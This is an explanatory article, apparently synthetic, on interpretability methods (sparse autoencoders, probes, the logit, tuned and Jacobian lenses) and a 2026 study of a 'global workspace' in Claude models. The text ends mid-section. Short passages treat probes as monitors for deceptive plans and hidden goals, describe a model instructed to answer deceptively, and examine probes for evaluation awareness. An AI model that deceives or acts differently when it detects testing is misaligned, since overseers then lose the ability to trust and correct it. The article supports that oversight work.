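# Using partial interpretability findings to monitor and steer language model behaviour

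## What can be known about the inside of a language model without knowing all of it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce answers by repeating this step. Engineers design the network and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and nobody writes down what they mean. Interpretability researchers try to work this out. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the network's internal computations, has so far explained only parts of any large model.

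Some of those parts may already be useful. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a small set of internal representations that the company's Claude models can put into words and reason with. The paper compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the brain. By the researchers' measurements, the set accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity at any layer. The practical question is what anyone can safely do with such a finding while most of the network remains unexplained.

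### From a prompt to an answer

*MicroLens* (2026) traces the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The correct next word is "Austin", and the natural way to reach it is to first identify the state as Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. At this stage, the vector at the position of "Dallas" encodes little more than which word it is.

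Processing then runs through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take up something the model computed at "Dallas". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. Both parts add their results to the vector that was there before:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

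The vector at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position an activation. Because each layer adds to this vector, they can treat an activation as a sum of separate contributions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information.

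After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities.

*MicroLens* finds "Texas" in the intermediate layers using the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. At the position of "Dallas", "Texas" is among the top five words from layer 6 onward. At the last position, "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. That order fits a two-step computation in which the model finds the state and then its capital. The pattern does not seem unique to Gemma, since *ADAG* (2026) notes that earlier studies found very similar two-step circuitry in Claude Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

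### Concepts as directions

An activation in a large model consists of thousands of numbers. Inspecting them one at a time tells a researcher little, because the network's individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look at directions, which are fixed proportions across all the numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as Texas corresponds to one direction v. Researchers can measure how strongly an activation h carries the concept by multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding up the products. Adding v to h should push the model's behaviour toward the concept.

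This works often enough to be useful, though not everywhere. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which no single direction can capture. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model presumably handles far more than 4,000 concepts. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, which means that a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is active at the same time. Interference stays low because concepts are sparse, with nearly all of them absent on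 any given token.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which a single number stores two concepts. Concept A pushes the number up and concept B pushes it down. A decoder that can only rescale the number recovers at most half of the variation in each concept, because it treats the presence of B as a negative amount of A. A decoder that ignores negative values when it looks for A, and positive values when it looks for B, recovers both almost perfectly as long as the two rarely occur together. How much can be read from an activation therefore depends partly on the decoder. This is also true in theoretical models with many concepts, where a linear readout that must work for every combination of active concepts needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of how many are active, while methods that exploit sparsity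 need only roughly proportional growth.

The usual evidence for superposition in real models is that researchers find more interpretable directions than the model has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of directions extracted in 2024 from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions. This suggests superposition, but researchers choose how many directions such a method looks for, so the count does not establish how many concepts the model uses. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, partly because the same methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

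### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If concepts are overlapping directions, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does so without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns each activation h into a much longer list of coefficients z, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the coefficients as the weights. In the standard version, training minimises

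‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of z)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then examine the texts on which each direction is most active and give the direction a name. They usually call the named direction a feature.

Training produces one workable decomposition of the activations, and others would work about as well. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Frequent and clear-cut features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot, which is a problem for anyone interested in rare behaviour.

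To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, such as whether a statement is true, collects examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell their activations apart. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and compares it with a threshold. Probes need little enough computation to run while a model is in use, but they can detect only properties that someone thought to look for. A flexible classifier can also score well by fitting chance patterns in its training data. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one.

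### Reading and writing

Researchers can use a direction to read or to write. Reading means computing a readout (a score, a ranked list of words or a sentence) without changing the model's computation. Writing means changing an activation partway through the model, so that the remaining layers compute from the altered vector.

Steering is writing with the aim of changing behaviour. Its simplest form replaces h with h + αv, where v is the vector for a concept and α sets the strength. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what depends on it. For a direction v, the altered activation is

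h − (h·v / v·v) v

which has nothing left along v. A swap exchanges the strengths of two concept vectors and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Researchers test what they read in a model's internal representations by writing to them. When *MicroLens* replaces the Texas representation with the California one at the position of "Dallas", the model answers "Sacramento". If the Texas representation had been only a by-product, the answer would have stayed the same. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a by-product to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

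A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. If ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer another way. Success is also limited evidence, because adding a vector may disturb several concepts at once. A successful intervention shows that the direction has influence, but not how the model normally produces the behaviour.

The three main uses of these operations in AI safety are monitoring, steering (defined above) and verification. Monitoring means reading activations while a model works, for instance to catch a deceptive plan that never appears in its output. Verification means checking a claim about the model, such as that it has no hidden goal.

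A finding can be good enough for one use and worthless for another, because each use requires something different. A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies its target, and it can work even if the model doesn't use that signal. Steering needs a direction that the model does use. Verifying that something is absent requires high coverage, the share of the relevant processing that a tool can reveal, because a hidden goal could be in a part nobody has examined.

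### Three ways a finding can be partial

Addition gives a small example of incomplete coverage. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a part of a language model that represents numbers as positions on several circles, like clock faces of different sizes. On each circle, the model works out only the remainder when the sum is divided by that circle's period. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 2 gives 0, the circle of period 5 gives 4, and the circle of period 10 gives 4. A researcher who had found only the circle of period 2 would correctly understand how the model tracks odd and even numbers, but would not know how it arrives at 14 or how many circles were still missing. Even these three circles together cannot distinguish 14 from 4, so the model needs others.

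A finding can also be a correlate, meaning information that is in the activations but that the model does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where the model chose the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times chance.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap more directly. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke the probe's direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 features that weighed most in the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features from both groups flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that mattered only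 to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Part of that difference follows from the design, because the researchers selected the shared features for their effect on the answer. Even so, the features that flipped only 6% of answers were among those the probe weighted most heavily. They might still work well enough for monitoring, but steering with them would have little effect.

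A probe's name can also misdescribe what it detects. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary user messages as examples of real use. It labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user messages. She then had another model rewrite ordinary messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and the probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests. It labelled none of the informal, conversational prompts that stood in for tests, so "looks like a benchmark" would have been a better name for what it detected than "evaluation".

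The labels are debatable, since a question with four lettered options is itself some evidence of a test, and the conversational prompts were only a proxy. When Devbunova retrained the probe on data in which format and purpose varied separately, false alarms on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%, and the probe caught all of the conversational prompts. The retrained probe may have partly learned to tell the source datasets apart. Even so, the original probe's name was unjustified, because the original data could not distinguish purpose from layout.

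A feature's label can be too coarse as well as wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a sparse-autoencoder feature that seems to represent "starts with S" but stays inactive on "short", because a separate feature for that word is active instead. The label fits most of the time, but it would mislead anyone who took the feature's inactivity as proof that no word starting with S was present.

### Global workspace theory

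The structure that Gurnee and colleagues describe takes its name from a theory of the human mind. In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation, and that a shared channel, the global workspace, connects them. The workspace broadcasts any information that enters it to the other processors, which can then use it. Speech receives the broadcast too, which is why people can report what is in the workspace. The channel has little capacity, so contents compete for entry, and people who concentrate on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit in plain view.

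Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of the theory, in which cells with long-range connections sustain the selected content and share it across the cortex. All of this concerns access, meaning which information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Whether access brings felt experience is widely disputed. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache hold that entry into the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and experiments on what a model can report and reason with do not settle whether it feels anything.

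## How is the workspace-like structure found and read?

In global workspace theory, people can report whatever is in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore began by looking for internal representations that a model can put into words, then tested whether these had the other properties of a workspace. Their tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream at each layer. It builds on two older methods that also turn activations into lists of words.

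### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Before a language model applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, it rescales the final activation to a standard size (normalisation). In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied the same operations to activations from earlier layers. This is the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The readout shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

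The logit lens works well in the last few layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with W_U. Halfway through the network, "spider" may be strongly present in a direction that W_U links to an unrelated word.

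*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a correction. For each layer, researchers train a matrix and a constant vector that translate activations into the coordinates of the final layer. They train them so that the predictions read from the translated activations match the model's final output distribution as closely as possible.

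This makes the tuned lens good at predicting what the model will say, but poor at showing how it gets there. If the answer can be guessed from an early activation, a translator scores best by giving the answer early. Gurnee and colleagues show this on a prompt where the model had to think of Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below layer 58, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". (Layer numbers from this paper are percentages of the network's depth.)

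### From a small push to a list of words

The J-lens is based on how a slight change to an activation would affect what the model is likely to say.

Take the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a very small vector δ to it. The remaining layers carry this push forward, and attention spreads it to later positions. The final-layer residual stream therefore changes a little at position t and at the positions after it. For a small enough push, the change at a position t′ is proportional to δ:

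change in h_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)] δ

The expression in square brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final activation changes with the j-th number of the earlier activation.

There is a separate Jacobian for every pair of positions in every prompt. The J-lens replaces them all with one average matrix per layer:

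J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in training. To read an activation, they let this matrix stand in for all the layers that come after ℓ, and then apply the model's usual last steps:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

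In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 output only the count when prompted to count to five and "introspect deeply". In the middle layers, the J-lens also listed "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the task, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the final few layers, it listed the next token of the count instead.

### Why average?

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how that prompt uses the concept. If a prompt asks how many legs an animal has, pushing the activation toward "spider" makes "8" more likely. If it asks what the animal builds, the same push makes "web" more likely. Few of a thousand unrelated texts ask about legs, so averaging the Jacobian over them mostly removes the effect on "8". The effect on "spider" itself should remain, because it doesn't depend on one particular question. The average therefore favours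 what the model could say in a suitable context over what it is about to say in the current prompt. It presumably also keeps some associations, since spiders and webs often appear together in text.

The average includes later positions for a similar reason. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models typically retrieve "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point but a plausible later one, so a method based only on the next word can easily miss it.

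The contribution of later positions is less clear. The review notes that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, and it attributes the rest of the gain to later positions. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, tried similar restrictions on the open model Qwen3-8B. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words. The average per prompt was 18.7 for the standard J-lens, 17.1 for a version that used only each position's effect on itself, and 15.0 for a version that excluded those effects. This suggests that much of the information is available from the current position alone. The tests aren't directly comparable, though, because Anthropic's score measures whether the concept ranks highly at any layer,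 and Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens as a baseline.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. These are mainly pairs of nearby positions, plus pairs involving a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by them. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the strongest 1%, it fell to 16.5. Averaging over all pairs apparently adds some noise, but discarding too many loses real signal.

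### What it takes to compute

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural networks, can start from one number in the final activation and work backwards, giving one row of the Jacobian for every layer in a single pass. A model whose activations contain 4,000 numbers needs 4,000 such passes per prompt. Anthropic's pseudocode sums the effects on all later positions instead of averaging them. For prompts of equal length, this changes J_ℓ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation step removes.

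Fitting a J-lens takes few prompts. In Anthropic's tests, it beat both older lenses with as few as ten prompts, and more data brought modest improvements. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports fitting a lens to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight data-centre GPUs. Once the lens is fitted, each readout needs just one extra matrix multiplication per layer. *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made matrices for open models.

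The details of the method make little difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer because the last layer is heavily specialised in predicting the next token and sometimes added noise to the readouts. They also tried using medians instead of means and holding the attention patterns fixed, with broadly similar results.

Even on average, the lens is an approximation, because it describes the effect of very small changes, while real activations are large and the later layers are not linear. *REVEAL* (2026) identifies normalisation as another source of error. Its effect depends on the context, so averaging changes in the residual stream and then normalising is different from averaging the changes in the token scores.

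### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show how the lens works, if we ignore normalisation. Let the activation be h = (3, 1), and let the rows of the unembedding matrix be

spider = (0, 1)
ant = (1, 0)

Suppose that the later layers, on average, exchange the two coordinates, so that J turns (a, b) into (b, a).

The logit lens multiplies h by the output vectors directly. "Spider" scores 0×3 + 1×1 = 1 and "ant" scores 1×3 + 0×1 = 3, so "ant" comes first. The J-lens first computes Jh = (1, 3), which gives "spider" a score of 3 and "ant" a score of 1, so "spider" comes first. The logit lens ranks them wrongly because h already favours "spider", but in different coordinates from those of the output vectors.

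The same calculation gives each word a direction at the earlier layer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write this J-lens vector as

v = Jᵀu

where u is the word's output vector and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. For a push of fixed size, v is the direction that most increases the word's score. Here the J-lens vector of "spider" is (1, 0) and that of "ant" is (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) consists of 3 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", and these amounts are its lens coordinates.

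A swap exchanges the two coordinates, so the activation becomes (1, 3). J turns it into (3, 1), and the J-lens now ranks "ant" first by 3 to 1. If h had a third coordinate, along a direction at right angles to both vectors, the swap would not change it.

In real models the J-lens vectors of two words usually overlap, so the researchers can't read the coordinates off by simple multiplication. They put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

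c = V⁺h
new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the amounts of the two vectors whose sum comes closest to h, and σ swaps those amounts. Suppose the vector for "ant" were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Its dot product with h = (3, 1) gives "ant" a score of 2.6, nearly as high as the 3 for "spider", but most of that score comes from the overlap between the two vectors. The pseudoinverse finds 2.25 units of "spider" and 1.25 of "ant". After the swap, the activation is (2.6, 1.8), and the scores are 2.6 for "spider" and 3 for "ant".

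Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question about the animal that spins webs. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in this way, the model changed its answer from 8 legs to 6.

### Comparing the lenses

*J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens and the J-lens to the same prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. In lower layers, it shows tentative next words such as "been" and "not". With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" rank above it at layer 25.

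Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and measured how highly each lens ranked that concept. The J-lens came first on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts. It is trained to predict the next token, which on those prompts was only a full stop or a line break, so there was little reason to expect it to show anything else.

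The order reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens does best, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the steps before the answer. The best lens therefore depends on the purpose, and the tuned lens is better suited to forecasting the output early.

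J-lens vectors also influence the model more than vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens. On the two-step questions, ablating the J-lens vector of the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens vectors also succeeded more often in all three sizes of Claude tested. The other two lenses' vectors did have a smaller effect in these tests, so Barez and colleagues go a little too far when they describe those lenses as largely without value for interventions.

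*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that averaged derivatives work better than a trained translator because the translator learns correlations. It learns what usually appears in the final layer when the model is representing basketball, including everything that later layers tend to compute from that representation. A derivative measures the effect of representing basketball very slightly more strongly. Such a small change doesn't trigger the further processing, so the readout stays closer to what is in the activation now.

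Yan and colleagues have a result that seems to conflict with this. They treat the average final activation at the current and later positions as a function f of the current activation, and apply an identity from statistics. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to f. Under this assumption, averaging derivatives and fitting a line to the data give exactly the same matrix.

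The conflict is smaller than it looks because real activations are not Gaussian, the final activation also depends on other positions, and the tuned lens has a different target, the next-token distribution. Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that the gap between correlation and derivative matters in practice. They used the same identity to build a related lens for longer words from correlations alone, and found that it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The identity still helps show where the J-lens should be least accurate. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-linearity and from non-Gaussian activations both shrink toward the final layer, which would help explain why readouts from early layers are poor.

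### From J-lens vectors to the J-space

Researchers can use J-lens vectors to produce a ranked list of words, to measure a single word by multiplying the activation by that word's vector, or to find the small set of vectors that best rebuilds the activation. These methods can give different answers. If "spider" is strongly present, "spiders" and "arachnid" may also rank highly because their vectors overlap with it. Rebuilding the activation usually gives a less repetitive list because it rarely selects a vector that adds nothing new.

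The J-space is defined through this kind of rebuilding. It contains every activation of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

where the v's are J-lens vectors for k different tokens and none of the amounts a is negative. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less, and say that the exact choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The term "J-space" is meaningful only because k is limited. A model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors together can usually produce any activation, in many different ways. Without the limit, almost everything would count as part of the J-space.

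The J-space is therefore a union of cones, one for every possible choice of k tokens, and not a linear subspace. A subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of any point. Suppose there are three J-lens vectors at right angles and k = 1. The J-space then consists of three half-lines that start at the origin, like the edges that meet in the corner of a room. Adding nonzero points from two different half-lines gives a point on neither, and the negative of a nonzero point lies behind the corner. With larger k, the half-lines become wider cones.

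The J-space is a set of patterns that the residual stream can take, mixed in with everything else the stream carries. It has no neurons of its own. To separate it from the rest of an activation, the researchers define the activation's J-space component as the closest point in the J-space. Finding the exact point would require checking an impractically large number of token combinations, so they use a fast approximate search. Murphy and Brostow use the term "J-space" more loosely for the geometry of the whole set of J-lens vectors, without any limit on how many are active.

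### Which layers?

The J-lens gives a list of words at every layer, but the lists are not equally meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues looked at 25 evenly spaced layers and concluded that the J-space behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth.

They began by comparing the J-lens vectors of different layers, checking whether words with similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. The layers fell into an early block covering about a third of the network, a long middle block, and a short late one. Four other measurements changed at roughly the same depths:

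| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps steeply |
| How strongly the readout favours a few words | Close to random | High | Falling |
| Whether the top word persists from one token to the next | Hardly | Most | Falling to chance |
| Share of dimensions that the J-lens vectors span | Small | Large | Larger still |

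The middle layers hold content that persists for several tokens and mostly differs from the next word. In the last few layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the upper boundary by inspecting these curves and have no principled definition of where the workspace ends. In some models the transitions are more gradual, and looking at only 25 layers makes them appear sharper than they are.

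All of these measurements rely on the J-lens, so the early layers may seem empty because the lens can't read them. Too little data is probably not the reason. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that a lens fitted on a single prompt showed the broad difference between early and late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, and that a hundred prompts gave nearly the same pattern as a thousand. The lens could still miss what is in the early layers because of a flaw in the method, which more data would not fix.

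To check the lower boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous input. They took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. They used 16 pairs of countries. At each layer they measured where the activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at some threshold.

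So something in the model does change at around that depth, whichever tool one uses. The change is gradual, with the switch becoming sharper from about layer 21 to layer 42. The experiment covers only country names and does not help locate the upper boundary.

Other researchers have started to take the range as given. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) converts 38–92% into layers 24 to 58 of a different model and averages its readouts over them. Fixing the range in advance prevents the researchers from picking whichever layers give the best result, but it assumes that boundaries measured in Claude apply to other models.

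### How much does it hold?

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the number of active J-lens vectors by rebuilding activations from more and more of them. Adding even a random direction would improve the match a little, because a large enough collection always contains something that fits by chance. So they repeated the procedure with an equally large set of random directions, and stopped counting when the next J-lens vector improved the match less than the next random one. The count was near zero in the first third of the network and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the workspace layers.

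They then measured how much of the activation these vectors account for. At five workspace layers, they rebuilt activations from the median number of J-lens vectors, calculated the share of variance explained, and subtracted the share explained by the same number of vectors from the random set. The difference never exceeded 10%.

This number means that most of the variation in the residual stream lies outside what a few active J-lens vectors can describe. As *J-Space* points out, it does not mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and variance does not translate directly into an amount of information. A concept can contribute little to the variance and still matter a great deal to the answer. Counting sparse-autoencoder features gives a similar result. The share of features that line up closely with a few J-lens vectors peaks at around 15% in the middle of the network.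 This count excludes features that mainly trigger the next word.

Several vectors can represent one idea together, so 25 active vectors don't amount to 25 separate thoughts. To better estimate the number of ideas, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted how many of the list's words were among the top 25 in the J-lens readout at any workspace layer.

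When the listed words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, counting across layers. That number stayed flat as the list grew, and older words dropped out. At layer 79 alone, only one or two list words were present at a time, so the model seems to fit in more by holding different words at different layers. The count depends on the cut-off for treating a word as present, which was the top 25 here, but the researchers found the same overall pattern with other cut-offs.

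Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After the model had read a few animal names, nearly all 80 on the list were present in the J-space, including those it had not read yet. Since the model could not have been remembering words it had not seen, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category "animals", which the J-lens displays as many animal names. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour pushed most of the animals out, whereas within a category, words stayed present long after the model had read them. A change of subject seems to clear the J-space more than the passage of time does.

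Whether two thoughts appear at the same token also depends on the kind of mental work involved. In another experiment, the model was told to think about two other things while copying a sentence. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, they shared tokens about as often as chance would predict. Where one was among the top ten words, the other was too in 46% of cases, against 53% in a control that compared separate prompts. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer shared a token in only 9% of cases, against 29% in the control. The model mostly handled these two tasks at different tokens of the sentence it was copying. The arithmetic suffered somewhat, with the answer reaching the top five at some point in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had only the calculation to think about.

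## Does the model reason through this structure?

When the J-lens shows "spider" just before a model answers "8", the later layers may have used that representation, or it may have been only a by-product. The readout alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of the J-space and checked whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

### What the model reports

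In the simplest experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word stood out in the J-lens readout. The researchers repeated this for fourteen categories, with ten candidate answers in each. The answers the model was more likely to give generally ranked higher in the J-lens, and this agreement grew toward the end of the workspace layers.

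They then swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token position, and the model named rugby. In a larger test, they drew the replacement at random from the same category, leaving out the model's ten most likely answers. The swap reliably moved the replacement toward the top of the model's predictions. If the swap had only edited a record of a choice made elsewhere, it would not have had this effect.

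Still, a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a certain word, so adding the "Rugby" vector should favour "Rugby" even if the model had not stored its choice along that direction.

An experiment with injected concepts is harder to explain this way. The researchers told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They added one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at every position of this message. In most trials, the model named the injected concept. The injection did not make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply, before it had to name the thought, so the vector does not simply make the model say the word.

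Earlier versions of this experiment asked models whether they had noticed an injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the injection itself can push a model toward answering "yes", and that models are far better at detecting an intervention than at identifying it. A push toward "yes" cannot explain why the model names lightning in particular, but naming the concept does not show that the model recognised it as foreign. When the researchers injected nothing and started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which had already ranked high in the J-lens readout while the model was reading the question. The model may simply name whatever is prominent in the J-space at those positions.

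### Steps that the model does not write down

Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test, because the word the researchers insert is not the answer they expect. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the intermediate step, the model answered "6" rather than "ant", which suggests that a later computation used "ant" to retrieve the number of legs.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) shows why the choice of replacement matters. He and Wu trained small language models made of modules that can exchange information only through a shared workspace. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. The first prompt places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The second gives Bill the football and places him in the kitchen. They replaced the first prompt's message about who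 holds the football with the second prompt's message, then asked where the football was.

If the model ignores the message, it should answer "room". If the message already contains the finished answer, it should answer "kitchen". If the message contains only "Bill", and the location module looks him up in its own records, it should answer "hospital". The four main models answered "hospital", or its equivalent, in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the intervention. Cutting the connection could not have distinguished the last two possibilities, because a model trained to pass on finished answers also fails without it.

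By this standard, the soccer experiment is inconclusive, because the model would output "Rugby" whether it just repeated the inserted word or did something with it.

An arithmetic experiment separates these possibilities. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 goes through the intermediate values 21 and 42. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In both cases, the model applied the remaining steps to the inserted number.

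Swaps can also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and ended the next line with "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the plan, the line ended with "the morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which a simple push toward saying "light" would not explain.

In another test, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Exchanging the J-space contents for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its decision in both directions, although neither word was the answer.

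The researchers measured how often such swaps work on 50 two-hop questions, each with one unspoken intermediate fact. They picked each replacement at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the gap between Haiku and the larger models is only suggestive.

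### Could the swap have carried the answer with it?

These results would be weak evidence that the model reasons through an intermediate if the intermediate's vector already contained the answer. For example, the "spider" vector might overlap with "8" and the "ant" vector with "6", so swapping the animal vectors would also partly swap the numbers.

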